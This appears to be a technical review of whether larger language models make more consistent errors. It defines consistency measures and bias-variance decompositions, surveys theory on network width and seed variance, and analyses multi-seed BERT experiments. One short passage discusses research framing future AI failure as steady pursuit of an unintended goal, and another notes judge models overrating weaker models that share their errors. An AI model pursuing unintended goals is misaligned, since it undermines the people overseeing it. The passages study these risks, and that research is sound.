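# Do Larger Models Make More Consistent Errors? Evidence Across Parameter Count and Training Compute

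## What makes an error consistent, and how consistency is measured

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that it computes. When someone asks it the same question again, it may repeat a mistake, make a different one or answer correctly. An error is consistent to the extent that the model gives the same wrong answer when incidental details change but the meaning of the question does not.

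Larger models make fewer errors on most tests, but published studies disagree about whether their remaining errors are more consistent than those of smaller models. This is partly because the studies vary different factors and partly because they use different measures of consistency.

### Size, training and chance

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size, and the language models in this literature run from about half a billion parameters to several hundred billion. Training compute is the total arithmetic that a training run performs. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one:

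compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By that estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text uses as much compute as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Parameter count and training compute can therefore vary separately, and a comparison of "larger" with "smaller" models may vary one, the other or both. The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, falls in a regular way as they grow. It is roughly proportional to N raised to a negative power, where N is the parameter count. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its analysis on this relationship. But the relationship describes only the average penalty, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are the same ones each time.

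A number called the seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but often with nearly the same accuracy.

Chance also affects the finished model's answers. The temperature, a setting that the user controls, sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the software draws. Lowering it from 1 to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidate answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they have about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the top candidate. Two independent draws would differ 54% of the time at temperature 1 and 35% of the time at 0.5. The same model can therefore look much more consistent in one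 study than in another because the studies used different temperatures.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, is a collection of multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right.

### One question, four tests

A multiple-choice benchmark might ask whether (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mercury or (D) Venus has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in under ten hours. If a model answers Mercury, perhaps because Mercury has the shortest year, there are four ways to find out whether that error recurs.

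One test is to retrain the model from a new seed, with everything else unchanged, and ask it the same question. If models trained from many different seeds all answer Mercury, the cause is probably the data, the design or the training method, since only the random choices differ. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes the opposite outcome, known as predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same input. It cites earlier work in which random starting weights alone led to substantially different models. It also warns that several models can agree and still be wrong, which applies to all four tests. Retraining is the most expensive of the four, so evidence from it is scarcest for the largest models.

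Resampling keeps the model fixed and repeats the question with random decoding. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to formally define a repeated, or "self-consistent", error. If the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong, the method draws 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. An automatic check treats two answers as matching if each implies the other, and the error counts as repeated only if all 16 answers match. This test is strict, because a wrong answer that comes up 95% of the time appears in all 15 independent draws only about 46% of the time. The number of samples is part of the definition, so a study with 5 samples will find more repeated errors than one with 50.

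A third test is to reword the question, for example as "On which of these planets does one full rotation take the least time?" Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, applied this test to 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model write the paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. They turned off random decoding so that only the new wording could change an answer. Human annotators judged 92 to 98% of a sample of pairs to have exactly the same meaning, so a few paraphrases may have changed the question.

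Finally, one can test the same question on a model from a different company or with a different design. If that model also answers Mercury, the error probably has a shared source, such as a common misconception in both models' training text.

The same error can be consistent under one test and inconsistent under another. For example, ten training runs that differ only in seed might produce five models that always answer Mercury and five that always answer Jupiter. Resampling one of the Mercury models would show a perfectly consistent error, while retraining would show that the error depends on the seed. Both findings would be correct, but neither would predict how the models answer a reworded question.

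Experiments also mix the sources of variation, sometimes on purpose. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten sets of worked examples placed before it. Their measurements therefore combine resampling with a change of prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that when all the questions in one pass over a benchmark share a seed or a set of worked examples, errors on different questions become positively correlated, while independently drawn answers from the same model show no such pattern. Repeated passes of this kind give less independent evidence than one would expect from their number.

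A change of answer is not always a fault. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may give conflicting answers because the question has several reasonable readings, or because it demands a choice where the model has no preference. Benchmark questions with one right answer mostly avoid both problems, though a badly written item can still introduce them.

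### Who needs to know

A single pass can mislead evaluators about individual questions. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and compared its grade on each question's original wording with its most common grade across the paraphrases. The grade changed on 16% of the questions, but gains and losses nearly cancelled, so accuracy moved by only half a percentage point.

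Taking a vote over many samples from a model relies on wrong answers scattering. Agreement between samples is a useful sign of correctness on average, but a poor one on hard questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied four models that carry out tasks in several steps. On tasks where repeated runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, the models were right 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 41 to 65% on tasks with four or more sequences. Among the hardest tasks, however, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong. Roughly 70% of those were true errors, and the rest resulted from how the answers were marked. Tasks counted as hard if the models mostly failed them, so this group was bound to contain many wrong answers. Still, a user who sees only the agreement cannot tell which group a task belongs to. Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in an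 error detector that relies on disagreement between samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the detector scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers but only 0.46 for repeated errors, where guessing gives 0.5.

Shared errors are a problem when one model judges another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), each judge model marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own. When the judge's answer is wrong, it marks the same wrong answer from another model as correct, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a result by Kohli that nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

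Error consistency is also of interest for forecasting how very capable systems will fail. Hägele and colleagues ask whether such systems will steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended or behave erratically, in a way that resembles an industrial accident. They take consistent errors as a sign of the first kind of failure and scattered errors as a sign of the second. But repeating a mistake about planets is very different from pursuing a goal, so treating consistent errors as evidence of goal pursuit requires a separate argument.

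### Measures of disagreement and recurrence

For a given question, let p(a) be the probability that a draw gives answer a. A draw may be a new sample, seed or wording, depending on the test. Let g be the correct answer and m the most common answer. In the planet example, suppose Mercury has probability 0.6, Jupiter 0.3, Venus 0.1 and Earth 0.

The disagreement rate is the chance that two independent draws differ:

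D = 1 − Σ p(a)²

Here D = 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. When the draws are samples from one model, D is that model's self-disagreement, and when they are models from different seeds, 1 − D is the inter-seed agreement. Two different models with probabilities p₁ and p₂ disagree at a rate of 1 − Σ p₁(a) p₂(a). An estimate from a finite set of draws should exclude comparisons of a draw with itself, because these always agree.

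Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy (H) is zero if the answer is always the same and grows as the answers spread evenly over more options. The planet question has H ≈ 0.90. Raising e to that power gives about 2.5, the number of equally popular answers that would produce the same spread. Graham and colleagues use this measure after grouping compatible free-text answers.

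The flip rate, as Graham and colleagues define it, is the chance that a draw departs from the most common answer:

F = 1 − p(m)

For the planet question it is 0.4. Faghih and colleagues define flip rate differently. Theirs is the share of questions the model got right in the original wording for which the majority grade across paraphrases is wrong, together with the share of questions it got wrong for which the majority grade is right. They use "mismatch rate" for the share of all questions on which the original and majority results differ. Numbers from the two papers are not comparable, even when both are called flip rates.

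The disagreement rate D, the entropy H and the flip rate F make no use of the correct answer. They describe the consistency of answers in general, and a model that is right every time scores as perfectly consistent. To describe errors, one has to condition on being wrong. The chance that a wrong answer recurs on the next draw, taken over a set of questions, is

R = Σ (sum of p(a)² over the wrong answers) / Σ (1 − p(g))

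where the outer sums run over questions. The planet question alone gives (0.36 + 0.01) / 0.7, or about 53%. The denominator counts wrong answers, so a question that a model often gets wrong weighs more than one it seldom gets wrong.

One measure of error consistency is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues use it for multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, a public collection of results run by Stanford, the rate averaged 60% over pairs drawn from 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Because the measure counts only questions that both models get wrong, it excludes agreement on correct answers. It also doesn't show how often both models are wrong together. Calculating that rate requires each model's error rate and the correlation between their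 errors, which Gorbett and colleagues combine in a formula.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance in another way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to whether two systems are right or wrong on each item. Let c_obs be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If the accuracies are q₁ and q₂ and the errors are independent, the expected share is c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Then

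κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models with 90% accuracy made errors independently, they would match (both right or both wrong) on 82% of items. If they actually match on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means the models match only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always match.

Kappa has limits that matter when model size varies. It is undefined if both models are perfect, and it cannot be high if their accuracies differ much, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, κ can reach only 0.29, even if the weaker model fails on every item the stronger one does. A low kappa between a small and a large model may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy. The right-or-wrong version also counts two models as agreeing when one wrongly answers Mercury and the other wrongly answers Venus. Goel,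 Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise this and propose a variant that counts only matching answers as agreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. The variant keeps the form of the fraction above, and its chance level assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

### Bias and variance

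An older approach divides the error itself into a systematic part and a scattered part. It comes from problems where the answer is a number. Let y be the true value, f the prediction on one draw and f̄ the average prediction. Leaving aside noise in the true values,

mean of (y − f)² = (y − f̄)² + mean of (f − f̄)²

The term (y − f̄)² is the squared bias, or the squared error of the average prediction. The last term is the variance, which measures how widely predictions scatter around that average. If the true value is 10 and three draws give 12, 13 and 14, the squared bias is 9 and the variance is ⅔. They add up to a mean squared error of 9⅔, nearly all of which is systematic.

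The Brier version applies the same formula to multiple choice by writing each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen option. Its variance then equals the disagreement rate D, and its total error is twice the ordinary error rate. The share of error due to variance is therefore D divided by twice the error rate, if both are averaged over the same questions.

Most people would rather count an answer as simply right or wrong. Under this 0/1 loss, the average prediction makes no sense, and Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, replaces it with the most common prediction. The bias B of a question is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance V is the chance of departing from the most common answer, which is the flip rate F under another name. The error is then

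V, if the most common answer is right

1 − cV, if the most common answer is wrong

where c is the probability that an answer is right, given that it departs from the most common one. In the planet question, Mercury is the most common answer, so B = 1 and V = 0.4. Of the departures, three quarters go to Jupiter, so c = 0.75 and the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, as it should be.

The minus sign means that where the usual answer is wrong, scatter reduces the error, because some of the stray answers are correct. Bias and variance therefore do not simply add up across a benchmark, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) lists the 0/1 loss among those without a plain additive decomposition. With only two options, c is always 1. Hägele and colleagues print the formula with a factor of plus or minus one, which holds for two options but not for four. They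 do not compute a variance share from it.

An additive version does exist for the loss that language models minimise in training, which is −ln f(g), the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution r lies from a distribution s:

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(a) ln( r(a) / s(a) )

The central prediction f̄ is now a geometric mean: average the logarithms of the probabilities for each option, undo the logarithm, and rescale so that the results sum to one. The decomposition reads

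mean of −ln f(g) = −ln f̄(g) + mean of KL(f̄‖f)

with the bias term first and the variance term after it. Suppose that one draw gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, with a single wrong alternative. The central prediction is 0.5 for each option. The bias term is 0.69, the variance term 0.22, and their sum of 0.92 (after rounding) matches the mean loss. If a draw is a bare letter instead of a set of probabilities, every other option has probability zero and the logarithm is infinite, so users of this version must first add a small constant.

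The variance share of error is the variance divided by the total error. Hägele and colleagues call it error-incoherence and compute it mainly from the Kullback-Leibler version. In all versions, bias and variance depend on what the experimenter varies, so two papers can report "variance" for the same family of models but measure different things. Traditionally, experimenters vary the training run, whereas Hägele and colleagues hold one model fixed and vary samples and worked examples. Any error due to what stays fixed counts as bias. In the ten-seed example, resampling one of the Mercury models puts its whole error into bias, while a study across the ten seeds finds a large variance for the same question.

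### Two invented models

Two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions repeatedly. The small model is always right on 40 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 30. On each of the remaining 30, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The large model is always right on 80 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 5. On each of the remaining 15, it gives the right answer 70% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time.

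The small model's error rate is (30 + 30 × 0.6) / 100, or 48%, and the large model's is (5 + 15 × 0.3) / 100, or 9.5%. Self-disagreement, which comes only from the wavering questions, is also lower for the large model, at 15 × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / 100 = 6.3%, compared with 30 × (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) / 100 = 14.4% for the small one.

The recurrence of errors, R, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer recurs when the model answers the same question again. The small model is expected to give 48 wrong answers per pass, of which 30 are certain to recur and 18 recur with probability 0.6, so R = (30 + 10.8) / 48 = 85%. The large model is more consistent overall, but its errors are less likely to recur. Of its 9.5 expected wrong answers, 5 are certain to recur and 4.5 recur with probability 0.3, so R = (5 + 1.35) / 9.5 = 67%.

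| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 48% | 9.5% |
| Self-disagreement | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Flip rate | 12% | 4.5% |
| Mean answer entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that a wrong answer recurs on the next draw | 85% | 67% |
| Kappa between two draws, on right or wrong | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Variance share of error, Brier version | 15% | 33% |
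| Agreement when both draws are wrong | 100% | 100% |

All the measures that ignore the correct answer improve with model size. Kappa falls, even though the two draws match more often in the large model (93.7% against 85.6%), because two draws from an accurate model would often match by chance. Agreement when both draws are wrong does not change, because each question whose answer can vary between draws has only one possible wrong answer.

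Voting over many samples would raise the large model's accuracy from 90.5% to 95%. It would lower the small model's from 52% to 40%, because on the questions where the small model's answers vary, its most common answer is wrong. The 0/1 decomposition subtracts variance on such questions because varying from a wrong answer reduces error.

The example separates three results that are easy to confuse. The large model's answers are more consistent, since two draws differ less often. It also makes fewer repeated errors, 5 instead of 30. By the recurrence measure, however, repeated errors are not a larger share of its remaining errors. The arithmetic doesn't require this pattern. A large model that had learned all the wavering questions and none of the stubborn ones would have 30 errors left, all certain to recur.

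Even for a fixed pair of models, whether the larger one makes more consistent errors depends on which errors go into the denominator. Suppose that the temperature-0 answer is always the most common one, and apply the definition of Tan and colleagues. The small model is then wrong on 60 questions, its 30 stubborn ones and its 30 wavering ones, and half of those errors are repeated. The large model is wrong only on its 5 stubborn questions, and all of those errors are repeated. The repeated share rises from 50% to 100%, while the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer recurs falls from 85% to 67%. A definition that starts from the temperature-0 answer leaves out the large model's occasional errors on questions it usually gets right, but the recurrence measure counts them.

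## Why wider networks trained from different seeds tend to agree more

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of computing units called neurons. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. The theory of how seeds affect trained networks is mostly about width. It predicts that wider networks trained from different seeds produce more similar outputs, and experiments with image classifiers largely support this. The exceptions involve depth, repeated training data and models only just large enough to fit their data.

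### From starting weights to answers

Consider a network with one layer of N neurons whose output is the average of what the neurons contribute:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ cᵢ(x)

The contribution cᵢ(x) of neuron i depends on its weights, which start at random values. Before training, the contributions are independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution has variance s², the average over N neurons has variance s²/N. Each neuron's contribution varies as much in a wide network as in a narrow one, but the average varies less because it includes more neurons.

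During training the neurons stop being independent, because the algorithm adjusts all of them in response to the same output errors. Theorists therefore track the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel adds up effects from many weights, and it fluctuates from seed to seed by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Networks with slightly different kernels learn slightly different functions, so their outputs also differ roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the variance is proportional to 1/N. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) measured this decay with 20 networks that differed in their starting weights. The decay was the same whether the weights barely moved or moved enough for the network to learn new features. When a network learns features, its kernel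 changes as it trains. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) showed that calculating the variation between seeds then requires including the effect of fluctuating predictions on the kernel.

For example, suppose a network chooses between the answers Mercury and Jupiter, and the gap between its two scores is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.1 in Mercury's favor and a variance of 1/N.

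| Network | Standard deviation of the gap | Seeds that answer Jupiter | Pairs of seeds that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 100 | 0.10 | 16% | 27% |
| Width 200, or the average of two of width 100 | 0.07 | 8% | 14% |
| Width 400, or the average of four of width 100 | 0.05 | 2% | 4% |

Doubling the width halves the variance, and averaging the outputs of an ensemble of E separately trained networks divides it by E. Accuracy on this question falls from 16% to 2% as the networks widen, however, because the right answer is Jupiter and the average scores favor a wrong one. Lower variance makes this error more consistent, and only a change in the average scores can correct it.

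In a network with several hidden layers, each neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Doubling the parameter count by widening alone therefore increases the width by only about 41%, which reduces a variance proportional to 1/width by about 29%.

### The first measurements

Researchers once generally expected wider networks to agree less. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrote that in neural networks bias falls and variance rises with the number of neurons. Neal, Mittal and colleagues noticed in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) that the 1992 measurements did not support this claim, and repeated the test with modern training methods.

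They used networks with a single hidden layer. For each width, they drew 50 training sets by resampling the original data, trained one network on each, and computed the bias and variance of the predictions. Both fell as width increased on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (colour photographs). Both also fell when the training set contained only 100 digits, although a huge network might be expected to fit so few examples erratically. For this small-data test, they tuned the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights, separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily, so the result depends on reasonable tuning.

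The 50 networks differed in their training data as well as their seeds. To separate the two sources, Neal and colleagues trained 100 more networks at each width, combining 10 training sets with 10 seeds, and used the identity

total variance = average variance between seeds on one training set + variance between training sets after averaging over seeds

The variance due to the seed fell with width once the networks were large enough to fit their training data. The variance due to the training data rose slowly and then levelled off, so it accounted for most of the total in wide networks. A comparison across seeds therefore counts any mistakes caused by the shared training set as bias.

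Unlike adding width, adding layers increased variance. In plain networks, variance rose roughly in proportion to depth, though the deeper networks were also hard to train. With starting weights that keep signals from growing or shrinking across layers, bias fell with depth and variance rose only slightly. Test error increased by only about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers.

### Where variance rises before it falls

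Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, included much narrower networks and found that as width increased, variance first rose and then fell, while bias fell throughout. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in half, trained a 34-layer image classifier on each half, and repeated this for three random splits at each width, from an eighth of the standard value to four times it. The pattern recurred with other designs, data sets and loss functions. Deeper networks again had lower bias and higher variance, although variance differed by only around 0.01. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, notes that variance also rises and then falls early in some of the 2018 curves.

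A simplified model that Yang and colleagues solved exactly explains one way a hump can arise. The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps, and its first layer stays at its random starting weights. It has p neurons for an input of d numbers, and the training data are unlimited, so only the random first layer can cause variance. If p is smaller than d, this layer passes on a random, incomplete view of the input, and the network can learn only the part of the target that the view contains. Let γ = p/d. With almost no penalty on large weights, the formulas reduce to

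bias = (1 − γ)², variance = γ(1 − γ), total error = 1 − γ

for γ below 1, and all three are zero above it. A tiny network has low variance because it learns almost nothing from any seed. Variance peaks at γ = ½ and then falls. But the variance share of error is simply γ, which keeps rising. Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.75, variance drops from 0.25 to 0.19 while its share of the error climbs from 50% to 75%, because bias drops faster. As with the two invented models, agreement can rise along with the variance share of error.

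When training data are limited, the hump can become a sharp spike at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. As the model grows, test error may then fall, rise to a peak at the threshold and fall again, a pattern called double descent. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analysed this pattern in a model with a fixed random first layer, where the threshold lies at one parameter per training example. At that point only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to fit the noise in the labels and whatever the random features cannot express. Without a penalty on large weights, the variances from the seed and from label noise become infinite there. Extra parameters spread the effect of both over more features, and the seed variance then falls in proportion to 1/width.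 Bias and the variance from the choice of training data stay flat beyond the threshold, so all further improvement in this model comes from lower seed and noise variance.

*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) attributes the spike to an interaction in which the effect of the starting weights depends on which training examples the network receives. This is compatible with the account of d'Ascoli and colleagues, because the order in which they average puts this interaction into the seed term. In both accounts, averaging over many seeds removes the spike, and a penalty on large weights smooths it out.

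In practice the spike is often absent. Yang and colleagues usually saw test error fall steadily with width, since bias was much larger than variance. They obtained double descent by replacing some training labels with random ones. The threshold still matters when comparing two model sizes, because if both lie below the peak, the larger model can show more disagreement between seeds, even if still larger models would show less.

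### Networks of different widths that agree point by point

If seed variance keeps shrinking as width grows, networks should approach a single function, the infinite-width limit. That function depends on the parametrisation, which is how the designer scales outputs, starting weights and step sizes with width. Under one common parametrisation, each neuron changes less during training in wider networks, and an infinitely wide network learns no new features. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, scales the output and step sizes so that neurons change by a similar amount at every width.

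Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used μP to test how closely practical networks approach the infinite-width limit. They compared how networks of different widths scored the correct answer on individual test items, using the widest network to approximate the limit. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks of width 128 and above behaved almost identically throughout one pass over the data. The narrower networks matched the wide ones item by item, which is a much stronger result than equal accuracy.

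Networks needed more width to come close to the limit on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a width of about 512 was enough during four passes with heavily altered images. Small language models trained on Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) needed a width of around 4,000. For comparison, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. The required width also grew during training. On both tasks, networks of all widths agreed early, and then the narrow ones fell behind first. Models trained on web text showed the same pattern.

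### Why a wide network beats an ensemble of narrow ones

Seed variance accounts for only part of the performance gap between narrow and wide networks. Vyas and colleagues trained several networks at each width from different starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and averaged their outputs. This helped the narrow networks, but a single wide network still did better than the ensemble. Most of the gap was bias, which averaging doesn't remove, and it was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m.

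One explanation is that limited width not only makes the kernel vary from seed to seed but also shifts its average by an amount proportional to 1/N. The shift is the same for every seed, so averaging across seeds cannot remove it. In small test networks, the shift hardly changed how fast the kernel's components were learned, but it moved more of the target function into the slow ones, so all the narrow networks were late in learning the same parts of the task. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar difference. Widening can thus remove errors that narrow networks share, as well as errors that vary by seed.

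Averaging several narrow networks can lower loss more than training one wider network if enough of the loss comes from seed variance rather than bias. Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow network's loss is 0.10 above the infinite-width value, with 0.08 due to bias and 0.02 to seed variance, and that both are proportional to 1/N, where N is width. Averaging four such networks leaves an excess of 0.08 + 0.005 = 0.085. One network twice as wide has about as many parameters as the four together, and its excess is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the bias and variance amounts are swapped, the ensemble's excess is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, while the wide network's is still 0.05. For the same number of parameters, the ensemble always removes more variance, but only widening reduces bias. Real losses follow the 1/N rule only loosely. The loss curves that Vyas and colleagues fitted on ImageNet and Wikitext-103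 fell as other powers of width, which differed between the two tasks.

The relative size of bias and variance may explain why other researchers favour ensembles. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) concluded that, for a fixed computing budget, averaging several networks somewhat larger than the interpolation threshold appears to work best. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models with very little training text. The models were trained on 200 million tokens, repeated 8 to 16 times, with the penalty on large weights tuned for each model size. By extrapolation, a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its parameter count grew without limit, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members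 were added. Three members were enough to beat 3.43. However, even an unlimited ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than 3.43. Very small models evidently had a bias that averaging could not remove, as in the experiments with narrow networks.

These figures also give an estimate of seed variance. Averaging the members' log-probabilities produces the central prediction f̄ of the Kullback-Leibler decomposition, so the variance term is one model's expected loss minus that of an infinitely large ensemble. For the 300-million-parameter models, it is 3.57 − 3.34 = 0.23. Making a single model infinitely large would reduce the loss by only 0.14. The ensemble members differed in both starting weights and data order, and varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

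Kim, Kotha and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, well below the single-model limit of 3.43. If seed variance vanished as language models grew, averaging infinitely large models would not lower the loss, so the gap implies a seed variance of at least 0.26 that size alone does not remove. The estimate comes from only four model sizes, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, so the exact value is doubtful. But it is evidence against assuming that the 1/width rule holds for language models trained on many passes over a small data set.

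### Do networks forget where they started?

Training doesn't always erase the effect of the starting weights, which makes agreement between seeds harder to explain. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of their scale. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds for each setting. Under stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, with small steps and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the factor, although all these networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the spread.

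Other training methods removed most or all of the effect. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, which adapt their updates to the network as it trains, the spread was only 4 to 5 percentage points. A well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. The team argues that forgetting depends on the accumulated effect of step sizes and weight penalties, which explains why many more passes with tiny steps had so little effect.

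This experiment varied the scale of the starting weights and compared average accuracies, so it did not test whether models trained from two different seeds answer the same questions correctly. The ensembles of Kim, Kotha and colleagues suggest that the particular random draw can still matter. Their models used AdamW and unusually strong regularization, yet changing only the starting weights produced models different enough for averaging to help. Training may remove the effect of the starting weights' scale but preserve some effects of their particular values.

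### What may not hold for today's language models

The agreement across widths that Vyas and colleagues found depends on μP. When they trained language models under a standard parametrisation with the same step size at every width, the widest models failed to learn properly, and the other models' predictions no longer consistently approached those of wider models. A developer can retune the step size for each model, but then width is no longer the only difference between them.

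Repeating training data can also change how agreement varies with width. Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers for many passes on 50,000 images, half of them with wrong labels. Variance was much larger than with clean labels, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones. When they repeated 200,000 clean images instead, bias and variance on new images still approached zero as width grew, so repetition does not always stop wider networks from agreeing more. Language models that see most of their text once are closer to the single-pass experiments, but developers who run short of text may repeat it.

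Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider, and depth raised variance in the experiments on image classifiers. They also tend to train on more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite a common recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the data and about a hundred times the training compute. Vyas and colleagues compared widths at equal training time and explicitly made no claim about increasing both together. Since differences between widths grew during training, the extra training that large models receive could offset some of the agreement that width brings. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger, so answering that requires language models pretrained several times at each of several sizes.

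## Language models pretrained several times from different seeds

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, on general text. Published experiments that repeat pretraining from many seeds at several model sizes cover only models with fewer than half a billion parameters. In these experiments, the pretraining seed tends to have less effect in larger models. This does not make errors more consistent overall, because later training adds its own variation and agreement also depends on how long the models train.

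### Fifty BERT models of each size

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in words missing from a text. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples. Pretraining and fine-tuning each have their own seed. To separate the effects of the two seeds, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained five sizes of BERT from ten seeds each. The smallest, MINI, has 4 layers of width 256, and the largest, LARGE, has 24 layers of width 1,024. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times for each task, producing 50 finished models per size for each task. Their main task was MNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

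They define the instance accuracy of a test item, Acc, as the probability that a model of a given size gets the item right when both seeds are random. The share of the 50 models that answer correctly is an estimate of it. The probability of an error on the item then splits into three parts:

error = (1 − Acc)² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

The first part, the squared bias, is also the probability that two independently trained models both get the item wrong. Dividing its average by the error rate therefore gives the chance that an error recurs when both training stages are rerun with new seeds. The figures below are calculated from the averages that Zhong and colleagues report for MNLI.

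| Model | Error rate | Share of error due to pretraining seed | Share due to fine-tuning seed | Error recurs after new fine-tuning | Error recurs after new pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 25.6% | 7% | 14% | 86% | 79% |
| SMALL | 23.2% | 7% | 16% | 84% | 77% |
| MEDIUM | 21.1% | 7% | 19% | 81% | 74% |
| BASE | 18.7% | 5% | 23% | 77% | 72% |
| LARGE | 16.1% | 4% | 27% | 73% | 69% |

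An error counts as recurring here if both models are wrong, even if they choose different wrong labels. By this measure, larger BERT models make less consistent errors because of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning variance makes up a larger share of their total error, but about two-thirds of that increase comes from the total error shrinking by more than a third. The variance itself grew only from 0.036 to 0.043. Pretraining variance fell from 0.017 to 0.007, as the one-over-width argument would suggest, although the larger models are also deeper.

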